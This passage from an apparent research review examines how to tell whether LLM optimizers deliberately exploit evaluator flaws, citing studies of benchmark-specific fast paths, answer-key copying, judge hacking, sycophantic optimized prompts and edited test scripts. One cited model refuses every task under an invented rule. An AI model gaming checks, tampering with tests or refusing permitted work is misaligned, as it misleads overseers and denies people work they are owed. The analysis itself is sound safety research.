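The private-test results of Pelleriti and colleagues illustrate the first step. They come from EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 optimizer runs covering four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX), five language models and 16 tasks. Six tasks are mathematical and ten come from programming contests on the Japanese site AtCoder. Each run lasted 100 iterations. The dataset contains 10,672 distinct programs with their parents, scores and prompts, so other researchers can rerun a prompt with the same model or a different one.

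For the contest problems, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored every program that had set a new public record during a run. Across 30 pairs of framework and problem, the private result improved in 9, stayed the same in 12 and got worse in 9.

The paper reports overfitting rates of 30 percent or more for two of the four frameworks, but its counts give three: EvoX on 3 of 8, OpenEvolve on 3 of 9 and ShinkaEvolve on 2 of 6. The declines counted as overfitting vary widely in size. EvoX's three were 1, 3 and 45 rating points, and the smallest could easily be noise. Only three of the nine declines overall were larger than 200 points.

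On the problem ahc024, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. But OpenEvolve lost 1,995 on ahc046, so neither framework is consistently safer. On ahc027, three of the four frameworks got worse, and Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does. Perhaps some problems have public tests that represent the private ones poorly. We can't tell from the ratings whether a program lost points because the search kept a lucky constant or because the model tuned its code to the public tests.

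Rescoring the whole chain of record-setting programs is more useful than rescoring only the winner, because it can show which edit made the scores on known and unseen settings diverge. Gallego traced three runs this way and found that the two scores moved together until one edit, after which the known score kept rising and the unseen one fell. The engineer can then examine the model's input just before that edit. Later edits are generally more suspect. *The Little Scientist* (2026), which scored 36 evolved programs on a held-out benchmark, reports that more intense optimization did more damage to transfer, so it discounts surges late in a run.

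### Failed transfer does not mean blind search

Gallego's experiment is the best evidence against the usual inference. Three leading models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, wrote programs for Apple graphics chips inside a simple loop. The loop held one program at a time, asked the model for a revision, and kept the revision if it ran faster on a known set of test settings. After the search ended, Gallego scored the final program on a setting the loop had never measured. Of 53 wins on the known settings, 16 did not carry over to the new one.

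One of the 16 involved the sumcheck protocol, a building block of cryptographic proofs. In every test setting, the parameter $d$ was 2. In the fourth round, Opus added a fast path for that value and described it as "the benchmark case". The winning program ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on the tests but only 0.90 times as fast on the unseen setting, where $d$ was 3. GPT-5.5 gave a similar reason for one of its edits, writing that "the benchmark sizes are already known". The instructions were to write code that handles any setting. If these remarks reflect what led to the edits, the models used information about the tests to write code that would not transfer.

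Another of Opus's failures has no such signs. On a multiplication task, it rewrote a shared subroutine and made the measured mode 2.10 times as fast. In the unmeasured mode, which calls the subroutine five times as often, the new version overloaded the chip's fast memory and ran at 0.34 times the original speed. Opus never mentioned that mode in ten rounds of reasoning. A table of transfer results would list this failure in the same way as the earlier one, even though the earlier one looks targeted and here Opus seems to have overlooked the unmeasured mode.

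Gallego argues that selection pressure alone produces this gaming, with no need for intent. That explanation fits the multiplication task well but the sumcheck program less well, since the model had named the benchmark before the loop selected anything.

Copying an answer key is a more blatant case. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that could read files left over from earlier evaluations. In six test suites, every run that exploited these files scored 100 percent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent. One agent mentioned "the ground truth expectation" in its recorded reasoning. This exploit would fail at the first step, as a lucky constant would.

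Failed transfer can even be evidence of targeting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets and found little overfitting in ordinary use, when the agents received only scores. They then gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximize the validation result at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result. By itself, such a gap in one of these runs points more to exploitation than to bad luck.

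### Errors that judges share

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model understood its judges because its exploit also works on other judges. The exploit may transfer because the judges share flaws, so we need to know how often they are wrong about the same things. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where scores change the weights of the model that writes the answers rather than deciding which programs stay in an archive. It is therefore better evidence about which flaws judges share than about how a search finds them.

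Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary text. The researchers then took the sample to which one reward model gave its highest score, out of up to 64, and scored it with the others. Reward models from different pretraining runs gave it significantly lower scores than those from the same run did. Part of the gain was therefore specific to the reward model used for selection, and changing the pretraining seed was enough to reveal this.

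Other exploits worked on every reward model. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against the average score of five reward models, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, against 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but those from a model trained for factual accuracy got shorter and left out numbers, which presumably left less to get wrong. Averaging the scores didn't prevent these changes because all five reward models scored them higher.

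A standard formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, shows how much a panel loses when its members make the same mistakes. If $k$ judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten LLM judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 among nine, worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 5.1 percent of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. As the panel grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.39 no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6 independent ones.

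Even accurate judges from different companies can share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. Hossain and colleagues likewise found the strongest dependence among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families under a shared prompt does not make their errors independent. Some of the measured correlation may come from the answer keys, since good judges can all be marked wrong together when a label is wrong or debatable.

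### Optimizing against one judge and scoring with another

Three papers from 2026 apply the second step of the procedure directly to judges, by optimizing answers against one judge and rescoring them with others. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics using its own verdicts as the reward, with no reference answers. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning so that it would keep making mistakes. The share of its own answers that the model approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed near 20 percent. Judges from other model families also accepted more of its wrong answers, with Llama's acceptance rate rising from 48 to 57 percent and Gemma's from 76 to 92 percent.

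In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained even smaller models against separate judges and found less transfer. Against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, one model's acceptance rate reached 100 percent while its accuracy fell from 33 to 9 percent. Wang then gave a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges.

The two results are closer than they look. Wang measures the rise in a judge's acceptance of wrong answers as a fraction of the possible rise. Answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 with Llama, which is essentially no transfer. Those that had fooled two larger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36. On the same scale, Zhou's figures are 0.17 for Llama and 0.65 for Gemma. Both papers find modest transfer to Llama at best, and Zhou's strong result comes from Gemma. Whether this kind of exploit transfers depends a lot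 on which second judge the engineer picks.

A weak judge may make many errors that other judges don't, so answers tuned to it may not fool them. Better judges can still miss some errors. The strongest judge accepted one of Wang's examples in which the working is fluent and correct until the last line, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. Wang cautions that the figures for that judge include some correct answers that the scoring script had misread.

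Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how misleading successful transfer can be. They trained models on open-ended requests, using small judges that had learned from the ratings of a much larger one. When the small judge gave a score without reasoning first, the large judge's ratings eventually fell as the small judge's rose. When the small judge reasoned before scoring, both sets of ratings rose together, which looks like real improvement. But when they read more than 100 answers from one model trained this way, they found that in every answer the model declined the task, cited an invented rule against it and praised its own refusal.

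These answers also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different questions and a different judge, GPT-4.1. In the creative-writing section, the judge preferred them to a Gemini model's answers about 90 percent of the time. An engineer who stopped at the second step would have reported a large, general gain.

### Blind proposals that every judge likes

The writer doesn't need to know anything about the judges for this to happen. In another experiment, Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each of a set of coding problems, with no training and no feedback, and then kept the program the judge scored highest. These proposals were blind, since the model wrote them before any judge had scored anything. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 programs instead of a single program widened the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points, while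 the true pass rate hardly changed.

Zhou also measured how often three judges accepted the same wrong programs. The first judge accepted 44.5 percent of them, and all three accepted 16.4 percent. So when the first judge accepted a wrong program, there was about a 37 percent chance that the other two did too. If the errors had been independent, the chance would have been about 15 percent. A search that used only the first judge would keep many programs that fool all three, even though neither the search nor the model would have any information about the other two.

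Adding judges to the loop can make this worse. When Zhou required three judges from different families to agree before rewarding an answer, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted still rose during training, from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

The third step helps only when the new judge relies on different evidence. Zhou's simplest remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. With this rule, the same model accepted 1.2 percent of the wrong answers, down from 72 percent when it was only told to recompute them. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem. On the coding problems, the rule made the smallest judge slightly worse because most of its own solutions were wrong.

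Human raters differ from LLM judges in some biases, so they might catch an exploit that depends on length. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that LLM judges' ratings of a text's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, against 0.44 for human ratings. A new type of software may not differ enough from LLM judges to help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper, faster class of automated grader and found that its errors, too, correlated with those of language models.

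### Adding what the model could see

To infer a flaw's origin from its kind, we have to know what information the model had. Suppose a gain vanishes on fresh items. The model may have memorized the old items if it could read them. If it saw only scores, it cannot have copied an answer, so luck is much more likely, though not certain, because scores also carry information. Gallego proves that a proposer can overfit even when the loop tells it only whether each candidate beat the last.

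If the gain holds on fresh items but disappears under independently written scoring code, the engineer needs to find out whether the model could read the original scoring code or error messages that revealed the flaw. If it could, it may have targeted the flaw, and the engineer can test for this by changing the flaw. If it couldn't, it probably proposed the exploit without knowing about the flaw, though it may have inferred the flaw from its scores.

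We learn least from access when many judges share the bias. A model whose training rewarded long, confident answers would write them for any judge, so those answers are blind proposals even when they fit this judge perfectly.

In one of Gallego's experiments, the instructions for three tasks accidentally revealed the setting reserved for testing the winning programs. Four winners contained a special branch for that setting, and all four passed the test. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran the searches with the same scoring, all four branches disappeared. On one task, GPT-5.5's winner had run 2.31 times as fast as the starting program on the reserved setting, but without the disclosure its winner ran at only 0.68 times the starting program's speed. Judged by the passing scores alone, the original code would have seemed to work in general, but the comparison shows that the models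 wrote those branches because they had read about the test.

### How rescoring goes wrong

A held-out set is no longer independent of the search once its results influence the next run. If an engineer rescores the winner, adjusts the loop and repeats this twenty times, the final program has in effect been selected on the held-out set too. *AIRA_2*, a 2026 paper on AI research agents, describes the same problem when a search uses one validation set both to improve its candidates and to choose the winner. It cites earlier experiments on machine-learning competitions in which choosing the final entry by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Nobody could choose that way in practice, but the difference shows how much a poor final choice can lower the medal rate.

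One remedy is to release less information. Bertran and colleagues told their agents only whether each submission had beaten the previous best. The number of possible sequences of such answers is limited, and this limits how far the final model can have adapted to the data. If $n$ is the number of validation items, $T$ the maximum number of submissions, and $\delta_j$ the allowed chance of error for the $j$-th record, the measured error rate is within

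$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

of the true one. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and 95 percent confidence overall, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. The agents did as well with these yes-or-no answers as with full scores, or better. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for agents that improve themselves, with an error budget spread over every possible history of decisions. Both schemes deal only with sample overfitting. A missing check is missing for all 5,000 items.

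Rare events can mislead in either direction. Suppose only one town in fifty has addresses far enough away to be worth skipping. A set of twenty new maps has a 67 percent chance of containing no such town. If it contains none, the planner that skips parcels would lose its advantage on the new maps, and the engineer would mistake a structural flaw for overfitting to the original sample. To prevent this, the new set should include every type of case that the original set did.

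The opposite error is to approve a program whose broken part never runs. In one of Gallego's searches, Gemini produced a program that was 36.5 times as fast as the original and correct on every known setting. It failed on the unseen setting because it had a wrong constant in a branch that the known settings never reached. Testing more settings like the known ones would not have exposed the error. Averages can also hide how rarely a program does well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) gives the example of a program that scores 12 percent nine times out of ten and 100 percent otherwise. Its average is 20.8 percent, higher than that of a program that always scores 20.

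Finally, a second evaluator may share the first one's gap. If the specification for the van planners never says that every parcel must arrive, two programmers working independently can both leave out the check. Judges can also inherit gaps through their training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones overstated the quality of the results, while a language model that had not seen those data revealed more gaming. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, answers that fooled small judges also fooled the large judge when the small judges had trained on its written reasoning. Answers that fooled small judges trained only on its ratings did not fool the large judge, even though these small judges agreed with it almost as often.

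It helps to test the second evaluator before relying on it, for example by giving it a planner that never leaves the depot, or a set of answers known to be wrong, and checking whether it scores them poorly. For panels of judges, Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes the judges share. These checks catch only the flaws someone thought to look for, so a gain that survives all three rescorings may still be an exploit.

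## Reading the exploit and the reasons the model gives

Rescoring a program shows what kind of flaw its exploit depends on, but not how the exploit got into the program. The natural next step is to read the program and the run's log. If the exploit is easy to follow, especially if a comment explains it, an engineer may well conclude that the model knew what it was doing.

Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what the engineer can read. Intelligibility means how readily a person can see what an exploit does and why it raises the score, but people use the word for three different things. The van planner that leaves out the farthest addresses could be intelligible in any of these senses. First, an engineer who studies it may work out afterward that its routes are short because it skips deliveries, and that the evaluator never counts parcels. Second, the code might contain a comment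 describing the strategy, such as "skip remote stops to reduce distance". Third, the log might show that the model noted, before it wrote the edit, that the evaluator doesn't check deliveries.

A model's understanding of an exploit after the fact is almost no evidence that it targeted the flaw. A comment is weak evidence, unless it contains something the model could only have learned from the evaluator. A note written before the edit that names the flaw is strong evidence.

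### Readable code from a blind proposal

People can often explain exploits that no part of the system understood. Ofria worked out how the digital organisms played dead, and anyone can see why GenProg's empty list counts as sorted.

A readable exploit is even weaker evidence of targeting when a language model wrote it. Language models are trained on human text and code, so we should expect tidy functions, sensible variable names and fluent comments whether the proposal was targeted or blind.

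An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the engineer initially puts the chance that the model targeted the missing parcel check at 20 percent. The table lists four possible findings and the chance of targeting after each one alone.

| What the engineer finds | Probability if targeted | Probability if blind | Likelihood ratio | Chance of targeting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
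| The exploit is easy to understand | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| A comment describes skipping the stops | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| Reasoning before the edit names the missing check | 40% | 1% | 40 | 91% |
| Reasoning before the edit does not name it | 60% | 99% | 0.61 | 13% |

Nearly all exploits are readable here, whether targeted or blind, so finding a readable one changes the estimated chance of targeting by only one percentage point. The intuition that readable means deliberate may come from older optimizers. If only 10 percent of blind proposals were readable, as might happen with random edits, the likelihood ratio would be 9.5 and the chance of targeting would rise to 70 percent.

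The comment is slightly better evidence, because a model that set out to skip stops is more likely to describe doing so. But a model might also skip remote stops for an innocent reason, such as keeping drivers within their shifts, and write the same comment.

### Optimized prompts that spell out the exploit

Prompt optimizers produce the clearest examples of candidates with their strategy written out in their text, because a prompt can change another model's behaviour only through its text. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used this in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* to make exploits easier to find. They ran GEPA, in which a reflecting model rewrites the prompt, on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards.

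One task used multiple-choice questions, half of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward favoured following the hint where there was one, and giving the right answer otherwise. Another task asked a model to build chains of words, such as rock, roll, dice, in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a familiar phrase, and then to criticize its own chain. The language model that graded the chain also read the criticism, so admitting a weak link could lower the score. In the last task, simulated users brought false or speculative ideas to a chatbot. Notes from earlier conversations showed whether each user tended to trust AI advice or check it, and the reward favoured agreeing only with users who tended to trust AI advice.

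GEPA's prompts described these exploits in plain English. One chatbot prompt had a rule for sorting users. If the notes showed that a user consulted doctors or lawyers and checked facts, the chatbot was to debunk the idea. If the user followed advice without review, the chatbot was to confirm the idea, with references to things like security reports and quantum technology.

Biddulph and Carroll also used reinforcement learning to train models on the same rewards, which leaves no optimized prompt to read. They compared prompts and trained models that exploited the reward about equally often. In all three tasks, most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described it, while the trained models mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. In the chatbot task, the trained models only sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's idea, and they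 very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

Next, a language model deleted the parts of the prompts that described the exploit and left the rest. The flawed reward generally fell, performance on what the researchers wanted rose, and the exploit became rarer. This is better evidence than reading the prompts alone, since it shows that the deleted sentences were causing the behaviour, but it doesn't show how the reflecting model came to write them.

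The rule's content is better evidence than its clarity of whether the model was targeting the reward. A blind proposer would hardly ever write an instruction to agree with trusting users and refute sceptical ones, and the reflecting model had seen scores from which it could infer that this scored well. The match between an odd rule and an odd reward therefore favours targeting, though selection over several rounds could have helped to assemble the rule. The prompts also often included advice to send sceptical users to mental health professionals, which matches the reward's requirement that replies to those users suggest talking to a human. This match is less convincing because a cautious model might give that advice under any reward. An engineer could test both matches by reversing the reward, so that it favoured agreeing with sceptical users, and checking whether the new prompts reversed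 the rule.

The chatbot's reasoning adds nothing here. When the prompt described the exploit, the reasoning explained it too, but that explanation was already in the prompt.

### Where readable prompts failed

Deleting the description sometimes left behind text that still caused the exploit. In the multiple-choice task, some hints were fake scripts that appeared to grade the answers. A line describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the answer from the script more often. For the chatbot, a line recommending jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to produce pseudoscience in support of the user's idea. The exploit was rarer than with the full prompt, and Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could spot such lines. But someone who read either line without knowing the reward would have little reason to suspect it.

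An optimized prompt may also leave out an exploit because the model already uses it without being told to. In an early version of the word-chain task, the instructions asked for criticism "with a ruthlessly critical eye", yet the model often wrote none even before GEPA had changed anything. Leaving out the criticism already avoided the lost points, so an optimized prompt could score well without mentioning the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll had to demand as many objections as possible to each link before the exploit could show up in the optimized prompts. An engineer who read only the optimized prompts from the early version might have wrongly concluded that there was no exploit. Measuring the exploit's rate under the starting prompt would catch this.

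In two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Some strategies may be hard to put into words. If so, GEPA's exploits are readable partly because it missed the ones that would have been unreadable. Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA produce a completely unreadable prompt. They say that optimizers guided by gradients, which calculate how each change to a prompt would affect a model's output, can produce random-looking strings that still work. They don't expect this from a language model unless someone trains it to write that way. So GEPA's prompts are readable largely because a language model writes them.

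### Gaming or a safety margin

People can disagree about whether a candidate's strategy is an exploit even when the strategy is explicit in the candidate's text. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) studied prompts that ask for text with checkable properties, such as a minimum number of sentences. They collected 148 that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 tries and had two optimizers rewrite them. TextGrad, the older optimizer, revises a prompt in response to a model's written criticism of the prompt's output. Their own optimizer, PrefPO, has a model compare the outputs of two prompts and then rewrites the prompt that lost.

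Some of the rewritten prompts imposed stricter requirements than the originals. TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Other prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200, or banned words that the task never mentioned. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking, and an LLM judge found it in 85.8 percent of TextGrad's prompts and 37.2 percent of PrefPO's.

The judge also flagged 12.8 percent of the original prompts, which no optimizer had touched. One of them asked for startup ideas for developing regions and for the answer to be in English. No person checked the flags, so the comparison between optimizers is more reliable than either rate. Some of the flagged edits look more like caution than gaming. A text of 65 sentences meets a minimum of 50, and a person would probably aim above the minimum too. But Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions rule out good answers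 for no reason and can make the text worse in ways the checks don't measure.

The definition of prompt hacking also includes a purpose. The judge's instructions describe it as adding unnecessary restrictions "in order to increase the chances" of passing. But the judge was given only the finished prompt and the criteria, so it could detect the extra restrictions but not their purpose.

The change to 65 sentences clearly depended on the requirement. If the requirement had been at least 30, the model would presumably have picked a different number. But the proposal is targeted only if it depends on the evaluator's flaw, which here is that the checks count sentences without measuring the quality of the text. The model might have added the same margin if a careful human editor had been scoring the results. The prompt's wording shows that the model was trying to meet the requirement, but not whether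 it was exploiting the flaw.

The wording also doesn't show why one optimizer did this so much more than the other. GPT-5 wrote the revisions for both, so the difference presumably comes from the loops around it. Singhal and colleagues suspect that restrictions build up less in PrefPO because it revises only the losing prompt each time.

Their study also gives some idea of how hard readability is to measure. Sixteen researchers and engineers rated a sample of the prompts for readability, quality of specification and ease of maintenance. Their agreement was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure is rough because each prompt had few raters, but it suggests that two engineers may well disagree about whether a candidate is easy to understand.

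### Puzzles that listed false skills

The description that comes with a candidate can also be wrong. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) provides an early example. It presents ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles to cover as many combinations of 20 programming skills as possible. In each cycle, the search picks a target combination, such as recursion with hashing, and prompts a language model for puzzles that need exactly those skills. A second model tries to solve each puzzle, and a third labels the skills the puzzle actually requires. That label determines where the puzzle goes in the archive.

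In preliminary experiments, the generator often wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the target skills in their descriptions anyway. The labelling model relied on the descriptions and filed the puzzles under rare combinations of skills. The search then used them as examples for later puzzles, and the misleading descriptions spread.

Dharna and colleagues retell this as deception, in which the generator was "lying about the necessary skills" and had found a way to avoid writing complex code. They add that it happened in a run that began with only three puzzles in the archive. Pourcel and colleagues use the plainer term "label hacking" for the same behaviour, and their published prompt suggests a simpler explanation. It contains the target skills, calls for a short description of each puzzle, and includes three example puzzles with their descriptions and skill lists. A model given "recursion,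 hashing" in its instructions is likely to repeat those words in the description, even if its code uses neither. The repetition would then come from the prompt and have no connection to the labelling model.

An echo seems much more likely than targeting. The labelling model produced the skill lists in the examples, so the generator could in principle have inferred from them that labels tend to follow descriptions. But it saw only three examples at a time, and the published prompt doesn't mention a labelling model. ACES also doesn't train the generator during a run, so the generator could build on earlier attempts only through the examples in its prompt.

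One could test this by giving the generator only honest examples and running it with two labelling models, one that reads descriptions and one that reads only code. If false skill lists were equally common with both, the generator wouldn't be targeting the labelling model's weakness. In that case, removing the target skills from the prompt should make the false lists disappear.

The search did a lot to spread the false labels, whatever their origin. ACES has about 21,700 possible combinations of skills, and its best runs filled only around 700, so a puzzle with a rare false label would often be the only one in its combination. The search takes one example from each of the three occupied combinations nearest its target, so it would pick that puzzle every time it drew on that combination.

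Pourcel and colleagues also thought of an exploit they never saw. ACES scores a puzzle as harder the less often the solver succeeds, but discards it if the solver fails all 50 attempts. A puzzle that accepted any answer with probability 1/50 would often get a near-perfect difficulty score. The prompt specified scores between 90 and 100 but not how ACES calculates them, so we can infer little from the trick's absence about whether the generator would have used it.

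To fix the labels, Pourcel and colleagues had a separate model call write each description without seeing the target skills. This removed the words the generator might have been echoing, but it would also have blocked a generator that was trying to mislead, so the fix doesn't show which explanation was right.

### What a reader of the code can catch

The labelling model in ACES made mistakes because it relied on a description. A judge that focuses on the code can do much better, at least at finding exploits. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with the test script and most of the test cases. The agents could read and edit all of these files. The study then looked for cheating with held-out tests, a check for edited test files, and language models that read the problem and the finished program.

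The language-model judges did best. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 caught all the known cases and raised one false alarm. The held-out tests added little. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, but four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three programs by Claude Code used shortcuts that worked for the problem's typical tests and also passed the held-out tests. Someone who reads the code can see that such a program doesn't solve the problem.

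The evidence for the judges is encouraging but limited. The comparison included only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and more than half were on the nine problems with unclear or faulty tests. People mostly reviewed programs that one of the methods had flagged, so they could have missed an exploit that none of the methods caught. Gabor and colleagues also cite other work in which judges did considerably worse on larger programs.

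The judges failed most clearly on problems where a test case was wrong and an agent had written a program to match it. GPT-5 was given the problem statement but not the tests, so it judged the incorrect code to be an honest mistake. A reader may need to see the evaluator as well as the candidate to recognize an exploit.

Recognizing an exploit doesn't show where it came from. One of Claude Code's programs solved small inputs by trying every possibility and printed 0 for all larger ones. Its comment reads "Most test cases with large n likely have answer 0 due to constraints", where "likely" suggests a guess about the tests. The shortcut was probably targeted if the agent had opened the test file and seen a lot of zeros, but blind if it was relying on a general idea of what contest tests look like. An engineer could check the log to see whether the agent had read the file.

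An arbitrary detail would be much stronger evidence. One of the contest problems asks for a pair of numbers, and for the smallest input any first number up to $10^{18}$ is correct, but the tests accept only 20250126. A program that returns this number for that input almost certainly didn't produce it by chance. The number could have come from the test file, from a sample in the problem statement, or from a copy of the problem in the model's training data. To rule out the training data, an engineer could change the accepted number and see whether the program changes with it.

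### Reasons written before the edit

A model's reasoning can give the same kind of information about an edit before the model makes it. If the model writes that the evaluator doesn't count parcels and then removes the farthest stops, the note is hard to explain if the model proposed the edit blindly. This is why Opus's remark about "the benchmark case" in Gallego's experiment is stronger evidence than the accompanying readable fast path.

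To be good evidence, such a note has to come from the edit that introduced the exploit, since a model that later receives the program as a parent may describe the exploit accurately without having had any part in it. The note should also mention the particular flaw, because a general remark about wanting a higher score would fit almost any edit. Even then, a model can notice a flaw without deliberately using it. It might observe that nobody counts parcels, decide to deliver them all anyway, and then drop some through a bug.

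Stated reasons can also make an edit look more innocent. In five of the runs that Gabor and colleagues examined, Gemini deleted the test script. The deletions were unwanted and look like tampering, but Gemini made them only after its program had passed the tests, and they gained it nothing. In at least one run, it had planned from the start to delete the script as the last step, after checking its work. The researchers think Gemini had learned in training to clean up its own test files.

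Another of Gemini's edits is harder to judge. After a failed test run, it rewrote part of the test script, and its reasoning attributed the failure to a fault in how the script handled input and output. But its final program worked with the original script. The rewrite also removed the time limit, which would help a slow program whatever the reason for the change. Gabor and colleagues counted the edit as cheating even though the submitted program was correct. An engineer shouldn't rely on the stated reason alone when it doesn't cover everything an edit does.

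Reasoning that doesn't mention a flaw is much weaker evidence. Biddulph and Carroll note that exploiting a coding task usually takes planning, which tends to show in the written reasoning, while a chatbot can decide to flatter someone without writing any reasoning first. Their trained models likewise exploited the rewards, often without mentioning the exploit in their reasoning. This is getting worse because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute.

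In the van example, a targeting model named the missing check 40 percent of the time, and the absence of any mention lowered the chance of targeting from 20 to 13 percent. If the model named the check only 10 percent of the time, the absence of a mention would lower the chance only to 18.5 percent. A mention would still raise the chance of targeting to 71 percent, provided that blind proposals were still as unlikely to include one.

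The loop can make it even less informative when the model's reasoning doesn't mention an exploit. Suppose an engineer adds a filter that discards any candidate whose reasoning mentions a flaw in the evaluator. The remaining exploits will be those the model didn't mention, and they will go into later prompts as examples of success. The reasoning is more useful as evidence if the engineer records it but doesn't use it to score or filter candidates.

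## Changing the model while the search stays the same

Rescoring and reading both use a finished run. An engineer who can start new runs can test the model's effect more directly by replacing the inner model, leaving the rest of the loop alone, and checking whether exploits become more or less common. If the difference is larger than chance would produce, the model accounts for it.

Changing only the model means keeping the same starting program, instructions, feedback, evaluator, rule for keeping candidates and budget. Even then, the two models soon work from different parent programs, some of which may already contain an exploit. To compare how often each model originates an exploit, the engineer can send every prompt from one finished run to both models and count the exploits in the replies. Full runs instead measure how the whole loop behaves with each model.

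Any model that sometimes writes an exploit will almost certainly produce one in a long enough run, so it is better to record how many proposals came before the first exploit than whether one ever appeared.

The budget also needs a unit. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The unit also matters when swapping models, because a model that reasons at length may use ten times as many tokens per proposal as another. It then gets more computation if the budget is a fixed number of proposals, but makes fewer proposals if the budget is a fixed number of tokens. Reporting both counts lets a reader check whether the result depends on the unit.

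Swapping the model shows whether the choice of model matters, but not whether a model was targeting the evaluator's flaw. Two models might each write van planners that skip the farthest addresses in 12 percent of cases, one because the evaluator doesn't count parcels and the other whether or not the evaluator counted parcels. To tell them apart, the engineer has to change the flaw as well as the model.

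### Replacing the model with a blind proposer

A more extreme swap replaces the language model with a method that has no understanding of the task. If that method finds the exploit about as quickly as the model did, finding it didn't require understanding the task.

Ferreira and colleagues tested four such methods on the autoresearch task. Random search, which chose values for the 14 settings without using earlier results, reached 0.9873 bits per byte on average. The other three, which use earlier scores to pick the next values, reached between 0.9768 and 0.9785. A mid-sized language model restricted to the same 14 settings reached 0.9904, worse than random search.

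Only random search is strictly blind. A tuner that learns from scores can move towards a flaw, because the flaw affects the scores. If such a tuner finds an exploit that random search misses, this shows that a search can reach the exploit using scores alone, without reading code or error messages.

These controls cover few kinds of exploit. The tuners could change only 14 constants in the training script, so they couldn't have deleted the timestamp code, as the agent at Listen Labs did, or written a table of answers. They couldn't have made the seed change on Karpathy's chart either, because the random seed isn't one of the 14 constants. A tuner's failure to find an exploit is therefore no evidence about exploits that require new code. Ferreira and colleagues also measured scores and memory failures, not exploits, so their results don't provide a blind exploit rate even for those 14 constants.

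Random edits to code can reach a wider range of programs, but in an ordinary programming language most of those programs would crash before they earned a score. Gurkan and colleagues compared a random operator with language models in a toy language of 17 basic commands. Even there, the random operator was a poor stand-in for a blind language model, because it didn't keep returning to the same few program structures as the models did. If an exploit is one of those structures, a test with random edits will badly underestimate how often the model writes it by accident.

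A better control is to give the same language model the same parents, but no scores, error messages or access to the evaluator, and count the exploits it still writes. Gurkan and colleagues ran their chains in almost this way, though they weren't looking for exploits.

### Two coding agents and the Quran

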